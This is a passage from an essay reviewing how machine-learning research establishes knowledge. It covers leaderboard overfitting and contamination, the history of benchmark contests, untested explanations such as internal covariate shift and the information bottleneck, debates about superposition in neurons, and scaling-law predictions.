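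Companies also learn from the questions Arena users ask. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. The model had overfitted to one audience's questions, which is a broader kind of overfitting than learning the quirks of particular test examples.

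Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, but it is still a reason to be cautious about their account of how the organisers behaved. It matters less for the experiment with identical copies.

### Progress in the 2010s and since

The charge of false progress fails for image classification in the 2010s. Years of competition on the same pictures produced models that were also better on new pictures, and the Kaggle results extend this to many other kinds of data. Hardt describes rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks from that period. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet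 era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The retests support the critics on the scores themselves. A claim that a network recognises pictures better than people do depends on the network's absolute accuracy, which varied by 14 points with Recht and colleagues' choice of correctly labeled pictures. A stable ranking across a decade of models also cannot show that very small improvements are real. AlexNet and the best ImageNet model were 26 points apart, whereas the leaf group's claim rests on a difference of 0.6 points.

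The objection is much stronger for language models, because contamination can change the ranking too. Hardt compares a contaminated model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing, which extends the principle of equal tuning to the test itself. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can also reverse the order of the strongest. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) reported Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

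Keeping test questions secret may not be enough. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, so they no longer separated the best models. Benchmarks with public test data did not saturate noticeably faster than the others, but those with questions selected by experts saturated more slowly. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on a cleaner subset.

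The progress of language models is still real. The leading models of 2024 solved new school problems about as well as old ones, and DeepSeek's and Tencent's base models kept nearly all of their scores when the leaked questions earned no credit. But a published score alone is no longer good evidence that one language model is better than another, especially when the gap is a few points and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

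## Historical studies of benchmarks and publication

Researchers who know that benchmark scores can mislead usually still need good scores to publish. Koch and Peterson (2024) trace how this came about in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. The two sociologists interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced formal evaluation to the field, the inventors of early learning methods and present-day critics. They also studied archives and counted papers by topic in a set of 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

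### From promises to contests

AI research began in the 1950s with no agreed way of telling good work from bad. Its founders disagreed about what intelligence was, and each group demonstrated its own theory on toy problems such as puzzles and imaginary blocks. Most American funding came from ARPA (later DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, which preferred to fund people rather than projects. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so at meetings they watched how other grant holders reacted to a talk. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) had similar memories, and one recalled that the performance metric was "Oh my God it does that?"

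The promises far exceeded the results. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline", and funders largely avoided the subject until the mid-1980s. AI as a whole suffered two slumps, known as AI winters. The second came in the late 1980s, after companies oversold expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that people enter by hand.

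In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, wanted to know right away what his money was buying. He proposed a contest in which every team's program would transcribe the same unfamiliar recordings. The program with the most correct words would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's used handwritten rules, while the company BBN's used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recorded speech which words probably produced a given sound. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had until then dismissed as "dumb engineering", beat the rules decisively.

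These contests became known as the Common Task Framework, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes their spread to DARPA's authority and money. DARPA made researchers compete on benchmarks but did not invent them; Hardt dates them to the late 1950s. Quanta Magazine treats BBN's win as a cause of an AI winter, whereas Koch and Peterson describe the contests as a response to one. Koch and Peterson's order of events is more convincing, at least for speech recognition, where funding had been short since Pierce's attack.

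Benchmarks soon spread beyond DARPA. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a graduate student, David Aha, created a repository of datasets that anyone could download. In 1993 Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the field's most famous benchmarks. The language researchers linked the change partly to growth. When everyone at a conference knew each other, they could judge work by talking about it, but a much larger community needed another way to keep track. Over time, a state-of-the-art score replaced theoretical novelty as the usual condition for publication at the main conferences.

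The most famous contest result came in 2012, when AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), many researchers still considered deep neural networks impractical and theoretically inelegant before then. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000, and its developers trained it on graphics cards, whose chips do many calculations at once. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to accept deep learning.

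### Agreement and its price

Koch and Peterson think benchmarking gave a quarrelsome field a way to agree. Researchers no longer had to settle what intelligence was, because they could use benchmark contests to find out which program made fewer mistakes. Newcomers could see what the field would count as a contribution, and funders could see what their money was producing. A large jump in the best score indicated an important idea, and small gains indicated steady progress. The result was some of the fastest progress in the field's history, which Koch and Peterson consider a challenge to the common belief that science advances best when scientists set their own goals.

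In exchange, the field came to care about accuracy above almost everything else. Machine-learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods learn from little data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced them. A new kind of program that learned to name trees from ten photographs per species and scored 85% might be more interesting than the leaf group's gate, but it would rank below every recent network in such a table. Koch and Peterson argue that when a career depends on record scores, the safest choice is to make a slight improvement to the current record holder.

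Companies strengthened this tendency after 2012. Larger networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, and firms such as Google and Facebook had the data and computers to train them. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the improvements from this approach might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, comparing it to a farm that gets excellent harvests from a single crop.

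Their main quantitative evidence is that papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while other approaches "effectively faded away". The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats this claim. The counts show that research on the older methods stayed roughly level while the field grew enormously, so these methods lost most of their share of attention. The claim is easy to misread as meaning that people stopped working on them.

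### Did the other approaches simply work less well?

An alternative explanation is that researchers moved to deep learning because it was better. Koch and Peterson concede much of this, writing that the other methods could not use graphics cards or large datasets as fully, so any field that cared about accuracy would probably have moved in the same direction.

The timing also makes it unlikely that benchmarks were enough to cause a monoculture. They dominated evaluation for about twenty years before 2012, when decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to reviewers who still valued theory and to limited computing power, which kept the methods close in accuracy. But if benchmarks narrow a field only once one method is far ahead, their influence is hard to distinguish from a sensible preference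 for what works.

Both sides cite the long neglect of neural networks as evidence. In his reply to the alchemy speech, LeCun blamed researchers who preferred methods that came with proofs. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, blame benchmarks, on which support vector machines then looked stronger. If LeCun is right, the theoretical values that benchmarking later pushed aside had held the field back for a decade. Koch and Peterson mention both the appeal of the proofs and the difficulty of training neural networks, so their history does not settle which explanation is right, though it does show that a benchmark brought neural networks back.

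Two further cases from Lotfi and colleagues are weaker than they seem. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997 but did not displace the established statistical programs until the mid-2010s, by which time computers were faster and data more plentiful. Lotfi and colleagues grant that benchmarks eventually confirmed the neural approach. They also cite the 2014 paper "Generative Adversarial Nets", which introduced a method in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. "Generative Adversarial Nets" claimed no superiority over existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for NIPS. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

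Hardt's group tested the narrower suspicion that the successful designs of the 2010s merely happened to suit ImageNet. The designs kept their order on ImageNot, the deliberately different dataset. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* adds that each design's relative improvement over its predecessors also held up. This is good evidence that the winning designs were better than the ones they beat, but it only concerns methods that researchers had already developed. No new dataset can show whether a neglected approach would have caught up after ten years of similar investment.

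"Worked less well" here also means less accurate. The older methods often need less data and give results that are easier to explain, and Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists still use them where training a deep network is impractical. Benchmarks plausibly made the move to deep learning more complete than it needed to be, because methods earned little credit for strengths other than accuracy, but they probably did not push the field towards a worse method.

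### Anything goes, except on the test set

Hardt tells much the same history but focuses more on why benchmarking succeeded. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he describes the method as one simple trick: researchers can do anything they like with the training set, then rank the models by their performance on the test set. In describing this work, his institute calls the benchmark the only mechanism that moderates the community's scientific activities.

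If this is right, poor reasoning does less damage in machine learning than in most sciences. The leaf group can add its gate because of a theory or a hunch, and if the gate makes the network worse, the score will usually fall. This helps explain how a field that rarely tests hypotheses properly could still produce better and better programs.

But the test set is a check only on what it measures. A better leaf network would score higher even if the group's explanation of the gate were nonsense. Koch and Peterson describe a much larger example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It won a long-running contest among structural biologists and effectively solved the prediction problem, but according to Koch and Peterson it brought nobody closer to understanding how proteins fold.

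Hardt accepts most of the case against benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming and favour large companies. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase Quanta repeated in its October 2026 interview, because they followed no scientific principles and should not have worked, but did. He adds that their success is an observation made in hindsight rather than a scientific lesson. That success shows that the field could progress with benchmarks, but not that it would have progressed more slowly with a broader system of evaluation.

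Hardt also expects the method to get harder to apply. As models overtake the people who mark their answers, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, Hardt explains, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

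Control over the choice of test has also shifted to the competitors. DARPA set a task that competitors had to accept, whereas a company announcing a new model can choose which results to feature, which makes benchmarks a weaker check on its claims. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that companies highlight and concluded that they serve market positioning more than scientific measurement. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, had already complained that a framework built for specific tasks was being used to claim general ability.

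### Publishing work that has no rank

Two papers at ICML 2026 proposed changing what conferences accept. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) wants reviewers to judge an idea by its "signatures", the patterns that should appear in real models if the idea is right. The researcher would state in advance where each pattern should and should not appear, then design the simplest experiment that could detect it. The leaf group, for example, would publish its test on unfamiliar backgrounds whether or not the gate set a record. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that small laboratories, which cannot compete on scale, can afford such experiments.

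Defenders of ranking answer that researchers can unconsciously adjust a tailor-made test until it confirms the explanation they favor, while a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez raises this objection and replies that clear predictions and negative controls (cases in which the pattern should be absent) can make tailored tests just as rigorous. The paper's hypothetical example suggests that this is harder than it sounds. In the example, the hypothesis is that the attention mechanism in language models makes them stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. If so, the text a model writes should resemble longer prompts more closely, and an older kind of network without attention, used as the control, should not show this pattern. But a longer prompt also contains more information about its topic, so almost any competent model should show the same pattern, and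 the older network might fail to show it simply because it writes badly.

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but add other routes to publication. A conference could score papers under several sets of criteria, such as novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best from each. It could also choose partly by lottery among papers of nearly equal quality, since reviewers' judgments are noisy and tend to rely on whatever is easy to check. Some venues and funds would be reserved for work that current measures cannot rank. They argue that ideas often prove useful for purposes their inventors never had in mind, but only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime. Graphics cards, for example, were developed for video games and later used to train neural networks.

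They also answer three objections to their plan. The first is that benchmark culture has produced AlphaFold and the modern language model, so nothing needs fixing. They reply that benchmarks selected these successes from unfashionable ideas that stubborn researchers had kept alive for decades. The second is that nobody can observe the innovations that benchmarks prevented, so the supposed loss can't be disproved. They concede that the lost ideas are unknowable, but compare the case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The third is that protected venues could shelter bad work. They accept that some of it will fail, and propose time limits and a later check on what the protected work achieved.

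The last of these replies is the most useful because it would produce evidence. Neither paper tests its proposal, and the comparison with conservation justifies keeping some variety but doesn't show how much a conference should give up for it. A conference could reserve a tenth of its places for work chosen without regard to scores, then compare after five years how often other researchers had built on that work and on the rest. Max Welling, another contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, credits solid benchmarking with "keeping us honest", and this trial would hold the reformers' proposals to the same standard.

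### Incentives and individual findings

Historical evidence is useful for showing what a field rewards. Interviews reveal what researchers believed would get them published, and counts of papers show where they put their effort. But people's memories change over decades, and a keyword search identifies a paper's topic but not its quality. Still, both kinds of evidence indicate that high scores led to publication and that most researchers pursued them. This helps explain bad habits such as unequal tuning.

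None of this can show that a particular result is false. The teams in DARPA's contests were competing for grants, which gave them a very strong incentive to win, and their main finding, that statistical methods recognise speech better than handwritten rules, was correct. A sceptic can use incentives to decide where to look for errors, but needs an experiment to find them. The Soap and Sophia papers both claimed a large speedup over AdamW, as their incentives encouraged, and only a retest showed that Soap's claim was much sounder.

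## Experiments on explanations of why methods work

The retests of Soap found that it trains small and medium-sized language models faster than AdamW, but they don't show why. Papers on new methods usually offer an explanation, and readers often cannot tell whether the researchers tested it or just found it plausible.

### Speculation in the form of explanation

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that papers pass off speculation as explanation. Readers then treat a guess as established because experts put it in a scientific paper. Lipton and Steinhardt object only to unlabeled speculation. One of their good examples is the paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. It compares dropout at length to sexual reproduction, but in a section headed "Motivation", so readers won't mistake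 the comparison for a finding. One of their bad examples is a claim in Steinhardt's own work that data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room, made without any experiment on the number of features.

They make a similar complaint about decorative mathematics. The paper that introduced Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, included a theorem about problems much simpler than training a neural network, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. People adopted Adam for its results anyway, and it became a standard tool.

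Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, make the more serious accusation of HARKing. They describe what they call "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, in which students start from the current best network and try modifications without any real hypothesis. When the score rises, the students continue in that direction until they have something publishable, and only then come up with an explanation.

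An untested explanation is HARKing only if the researchers also misreport the order of events. Suppose the leaf group wrote that it had tried forty components, that only the gate helped, and that the gate might work by ignoring the background. The explanation would still be untested, but readers would know it was a guess made after the results.

Gencoglu and colleagues propose results-blind review to prevent HARKing. Researchers would submit a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, reviewers would suggest improvements, and the accepted paper would be published whatever the experiments found. They concede that good reviewers are too scarce to do this for every paper. They also describe their paper as a discussion by insiders and do not measure how often HARKing happens.

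### What a higher score leaves open

The leaf group's 0.6-point improvement could come from ignoring the background, from the gate's extra parameters, or from the gate making the rest of the network easier to train. The improvement favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If it is equally likely under all three, it doesn't change their relative odds.

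An ablation doesn't separate these explanations, because removing the gate also removes its parameters and its effect on training. The group has to change only the supposed cause. It could replace the gate with a component of the same size that cannot reduce the influence of any part of the picture, or run the test with unfamiliar backgrounds. Suppose the gated network's performance drops less on the new backgrounds, and that this result has a probability of 80% if the background explanation is true and 20% if the extra parameters explain everything. Someone who started with even odds should now favour the background explanation by four to one.

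Gencoglu and colleagues cite a test of this kind on programs that design neural networks automatically. These programs used elaborate strategies to decide which design to try next. They produced good networks, but other researchers found that the strategies did no better than random choice, so the strategies did not explain the programs' success.

### Batch normalisation and the shift that did not matter

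The best-known case is batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. It makes networks train faster and more reliably, and within three years most deep-learning models used it by default.

A network processes its training photographs in batches, and each unit in a layer produces a number x for each photograph. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean μ from these numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ:

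x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

The term ε has the same purpose as in AdamW. The unit then passes on γx̂ + β, where the learned parameters γ and β set a new scale and centre. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four leaves. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 2.24, so the normalised numbers are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer raised all four original numbers by 10, the normalised ones would stay the same.

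Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation relied on that last property. Each layer learns from the output of earlier layers, which are also learning, so its inputs keep changing while it adapts to them. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and argued, in their paper's title as well as its text, that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it.

Lipton and Steinhardt use this as their main example of speculation in disguise. The 2015 paper never specified how to measure the shift, so its central claim was too vague to be clearly true or false. A later paper nevertheless called it well known that the shift makes deep networks hard to train. The name was also misleading, because statisticians use "covariate shift" for a narrower idea, a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels intact.

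Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, with batch normalisation, and with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise altered the mean and spread of every unit's output differently at each training step, which made the next layer's inputs less stable than in the network without normalisation. If batch normalisation worked by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have destroyed its advantage. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with batch normalisation alone, and much better than the one without normalisation.

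The noise was strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped the plain network from training at all. But this control is not quite fair, because the next normalisation step in the noisy network can remove part of the disturbance before it builds up, and the plain network has no such protection. A defender of the original account could therefore argue that batch normalisation helps by containing disturbances. That may be true, but the 2015 paper made a different claim, about the stability of each layer's inputs.

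Santurkar and colleagues also considered whether the mean and spread were the wrong things to measure, and compared a layer's gradient before and after an update to all the preceding layers. If the update had barely changed the layer's task, the two gradients should nearly match. By this measure, normalised networks had as much shift as plain ones, or more. The contrast was greatest in a simplified 25-layer network, where the plain version had almost no shift. In the normalised version, the two gradients were almost unrelated, yet it trained far better.

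They then tried other ways of normalising, which divide by a different kind of average. The layers' inputs shifted more with these methods than with no normalisation, but training sped up about as much as it did with batch normalisation. These results make it hard to maintain that batch normalisation works by reducing the shift, at least in the networks they tested.

### Trouble for the replacement

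Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the error surface smoother. On a smoother surface, the downhill direction given by the gradient stays roughly right for longer, so training can take larger steps, which means a higher learning rate. When they moved along the gradient from points on the training path, the gradient changed far less in the normalised network, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding batch normalisation to a layer makes the surface smoother.

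This account had a definite measure, so other researchers could check it. The most damaging check came in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, and it depends on a simple fact about curvature. Suppose the error is λw²/2, a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0, where λ measures how sharply the bowl curves. The gradient is λw, so a step with learning rate η gives

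w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If ηλ is less than 2, each step brings w closer to zero. If it is more than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. The steps therefore converge only if the curvature λ is below 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1.

Cohen and colleagues found that curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value, with or without batch normalisation. They then reinterpreted the 2018 evidence from Santurkar and colleagues. One of the original graphs, for a learning rate of 0.1, showed a roughness of about 20 for both networks, as the formula predicts. Another showed the network without batch normalisation as much rougher, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured roughness over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. Over the length of an actual step, the roughness of both networks was again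 2/η.

They concluded that there was no evidence that batch normalisation makes the surface smoother along the path that training takes. Their normalised network still trained faster than the plain one at every learning rate they tried, so something other than smoothness along the path must explain its speed. The smoothness over longer distances might explain why normalised networks tolerate larger steps. These experiments used small networks, only 5,000 pictures, and updates computed from all the pictures at once, so they don't show what happens in ordinary training. But the original graph at a learning rate of 0.1 came from ordinary training in small batches, and it also fits the new interpretation.

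*A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) is more favourable to the smoothness account but adds two qualifications. Earlier work had found the extra smoothness only at higher learning rates, and some normalised models in the paper's experiments were unstable early in training. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), which appeared in the same month as the smoothness account, offers a rival explanation. It suggests that batch normalization may help because it separates the length of a set of parameters from its direction, so training can adjust each separately. A simpler technique that does only this also speeds up training, which is some evidence for the idea.

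Researchers thus have strong evidence against the first explanation and no agreed replacement. Teaching material has been slow to reflect this. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) still introduces batch normalisation as a response to internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that smoothing may be the better explanation, but calls the two views complementary. This gives the older view too much credit, since the noise experiment directly contradicts its claim that the benefit comes from stable inputs.

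### Compression and sudden abilities

A much broader theory had similar problems. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used the idea of an "information bottleneck" to explain why trained networks do well on new examples. They estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct label. They reported that training had two phases, in which the network first learned to fit the labels and then spent much longer discarding details of the input that the labels did not depend on. In the leaf example, it might discard the colour of the table. They argued that the randomness of training on small batches caused this compression, and that the compression explained why the network did well on new examples.

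Andrew Saxe and colleagues varied the supposed causes one at a time in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). The original experiments had used units whose output always lies between −1 and 1. With the more common ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, the compression phase disappeared, but the networks could still do well on new examples, so compression wasn't necessary for that success. When they removed the randomness by computing every update from the whole training set, networks with the original units still compressed, so compression didn't depend on the randomness.

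Tishby's side replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information badly. Measurement was a problem for both sides, because the estimates depended on sorting each unit's outputs into bins. As training pushes the outputs of the original units towards −1 and 1, more of them land in the same few bins, and the estimated information falls. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed in 2019 that in ordinary networks of this type, which have no internal randomness, the true amount of information is either constant or infinite. The published curves had been tracking how closely the outputs cluster, which may still be important but is not the quantity the theory is about.

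Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" in 2022 for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero as models grew and then rose sharply, which suggested that the larger models had gained something new. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring can itself create such jumps.

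Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the probability of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore produces a graph of completely correct answers that stays almost flat and then climbs steeply.

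Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by changing the scoring rule. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. They also produced jumps in image networks, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by scoring them all-or-nothing. This is strong evidence that the scoring rule can cause the effect, but the effect can still matter, because someone who needs the correct sum gets little from a model that is right 0.1% of the time and much more from one that is right 60% of the time. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with partial credit. The choice of metric explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all.

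### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, are disputing an explanation that most of them had accepted. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron, or single unit, in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such mixtures was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same ones. Anthropic (2023) therefore described neurons as an unnatural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that translate a model's activity into a longer list of cleaner features.

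In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this explanation, including its use in that early work. If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, smaller networks should show more of it. Cammarata trained modernised versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one type of car, but not unrelated ones. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In an improved design with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata therefore attributes the apparent mixing to the old design and poor tools.

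Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, in a different model and with weaker tools. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak firing and on what counts as one thing.

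The dispute is mainly about that second choice. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as natural growth. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The connection makes sense once somebody points it out, but an inventive reader can connect almost any two things, so a convincing test must rely on something other than the reader's sense of what belongs together.

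Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran some tests of this kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then used the descriptions to make predictions. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text will usually have nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong outputs with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. They also accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

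Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fired for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John". A neuron that fires for unrelated inputs can thus have one clear effect. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out neurons that contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another.

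The strongest reply so far is a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had found that silencing the weakest 92% of the neuron outputs they tested raised their model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggested that few neurons matter at any moment. The post measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit on loss. Within each family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a simple description, nobody can follow 286,000 of them for every token. The post does not test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

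Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting superposition in the residual stream (the shared channel through which a language model's layers pass information) but not in the neurons. In this view, superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and compression is much more necessary in the residual stream.

There is also evidence from outside Goodfire that neurons are readable. Besides Shone and Dunlap's results, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. The pessimism of 2023 therefore looks excessive, though the 90% figure is a preliminary estimate by people who favour the idea.

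*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges a related assumption, that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. If so, adding more of a direction should only strengthen its concept. Hewitt found a single direction that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it he added. Some directions behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Hewitt accepts that adding directions often works well, but the experiment shows that researchers can't assume that a given direction will.

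### Explaining first and testing later

Scientists in every field explain results after seeing them, as Carnot did with the steam engine. This is a problem only if nobody tests the explanation, and in these cases people did. The experiments on batch normalisation were exactly the kind called for in the alchemy speech. Santurkar and colleagues cite the speech and thank Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. Their own explanation was also tested by experiment within three years.

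Lipton and Steinhardt report an argument that the people who invent methods need not be the ones who work out why they succeed, and this division of labour may also be sensible. AlexNet, for instance, combined several techniques without ablations, and some of those techniques later proved unnecessary. But its results were so important, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this for exceptional papers but reply that in many cases the checks would take only a few extra days. The argument also doesn't justify presenting a guess as a fact, since labelling it as a guess takes no computing time.

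These cases are a poor guide to how often such testing happens, because they are famous for having overturned or threatened popular ideas. Batch normalisation had more than 6,000 citations when Santurkar and colleagues tested its explanation, and a paper like the leaf group's will probably never attract as much attention. Nobody knows what share of the field's explanations are ever tested, or how many would survive testing. Trosten's survey recorded whether ten papers supported their own explanations, but not whether other researchers tested them later. To find out, someone could draw a few hundred papers at random, list the causes they propose, and search later work for experiments that changed those causes.

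A false explanation does little harm to people who only use the method. Batch normalisation worked just as well after its original explanation was challenged in 2018. A false explanation does harm when researchers use it to choose their next project. If Cammarata is right about superposition, interpretability researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks that were mostly not tangled, based on an explanation that few had tried to refute.

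## Predictions made in advance and success in use

Internal covariate shift was a proposed explanation for a result its inventors already had, and it failed when other researchers tested it. A prediction made in advance is better evidence because whoever makes it commits to an answer before anyone knows the correct one. Machine-learning researchers have predicted how well large networks would learn before training them. Trained networks have also predicted protein shapes and hurricane tracks before the answers were available.

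### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources spent on training it. In its simplest form it is

L = a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are numbers fitted to past runs. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%.

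On a graph with logarithmic scales, this formula gives a straight line, so researchers can train a few small models, draw the line and extend it. Suppose that runs of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations end with losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18. The line then predicts a loss of 2.52 for a run of 10²², a hundred times larger than the largest of these. If that run ended at 2.80, the loss predicted for an eighth of its compute, the law would have failed.

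In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that scaling laws held for language models over a very wide range of sizes, with separate laws for compute, the amount of text and the number of parameters. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, and the result matched closely. Outsiders cannot verify that the prediction came first, because OpenAI published it together with the result. But a company about to spend a large sum on one training run has a strong reason to want an accurate forecast.

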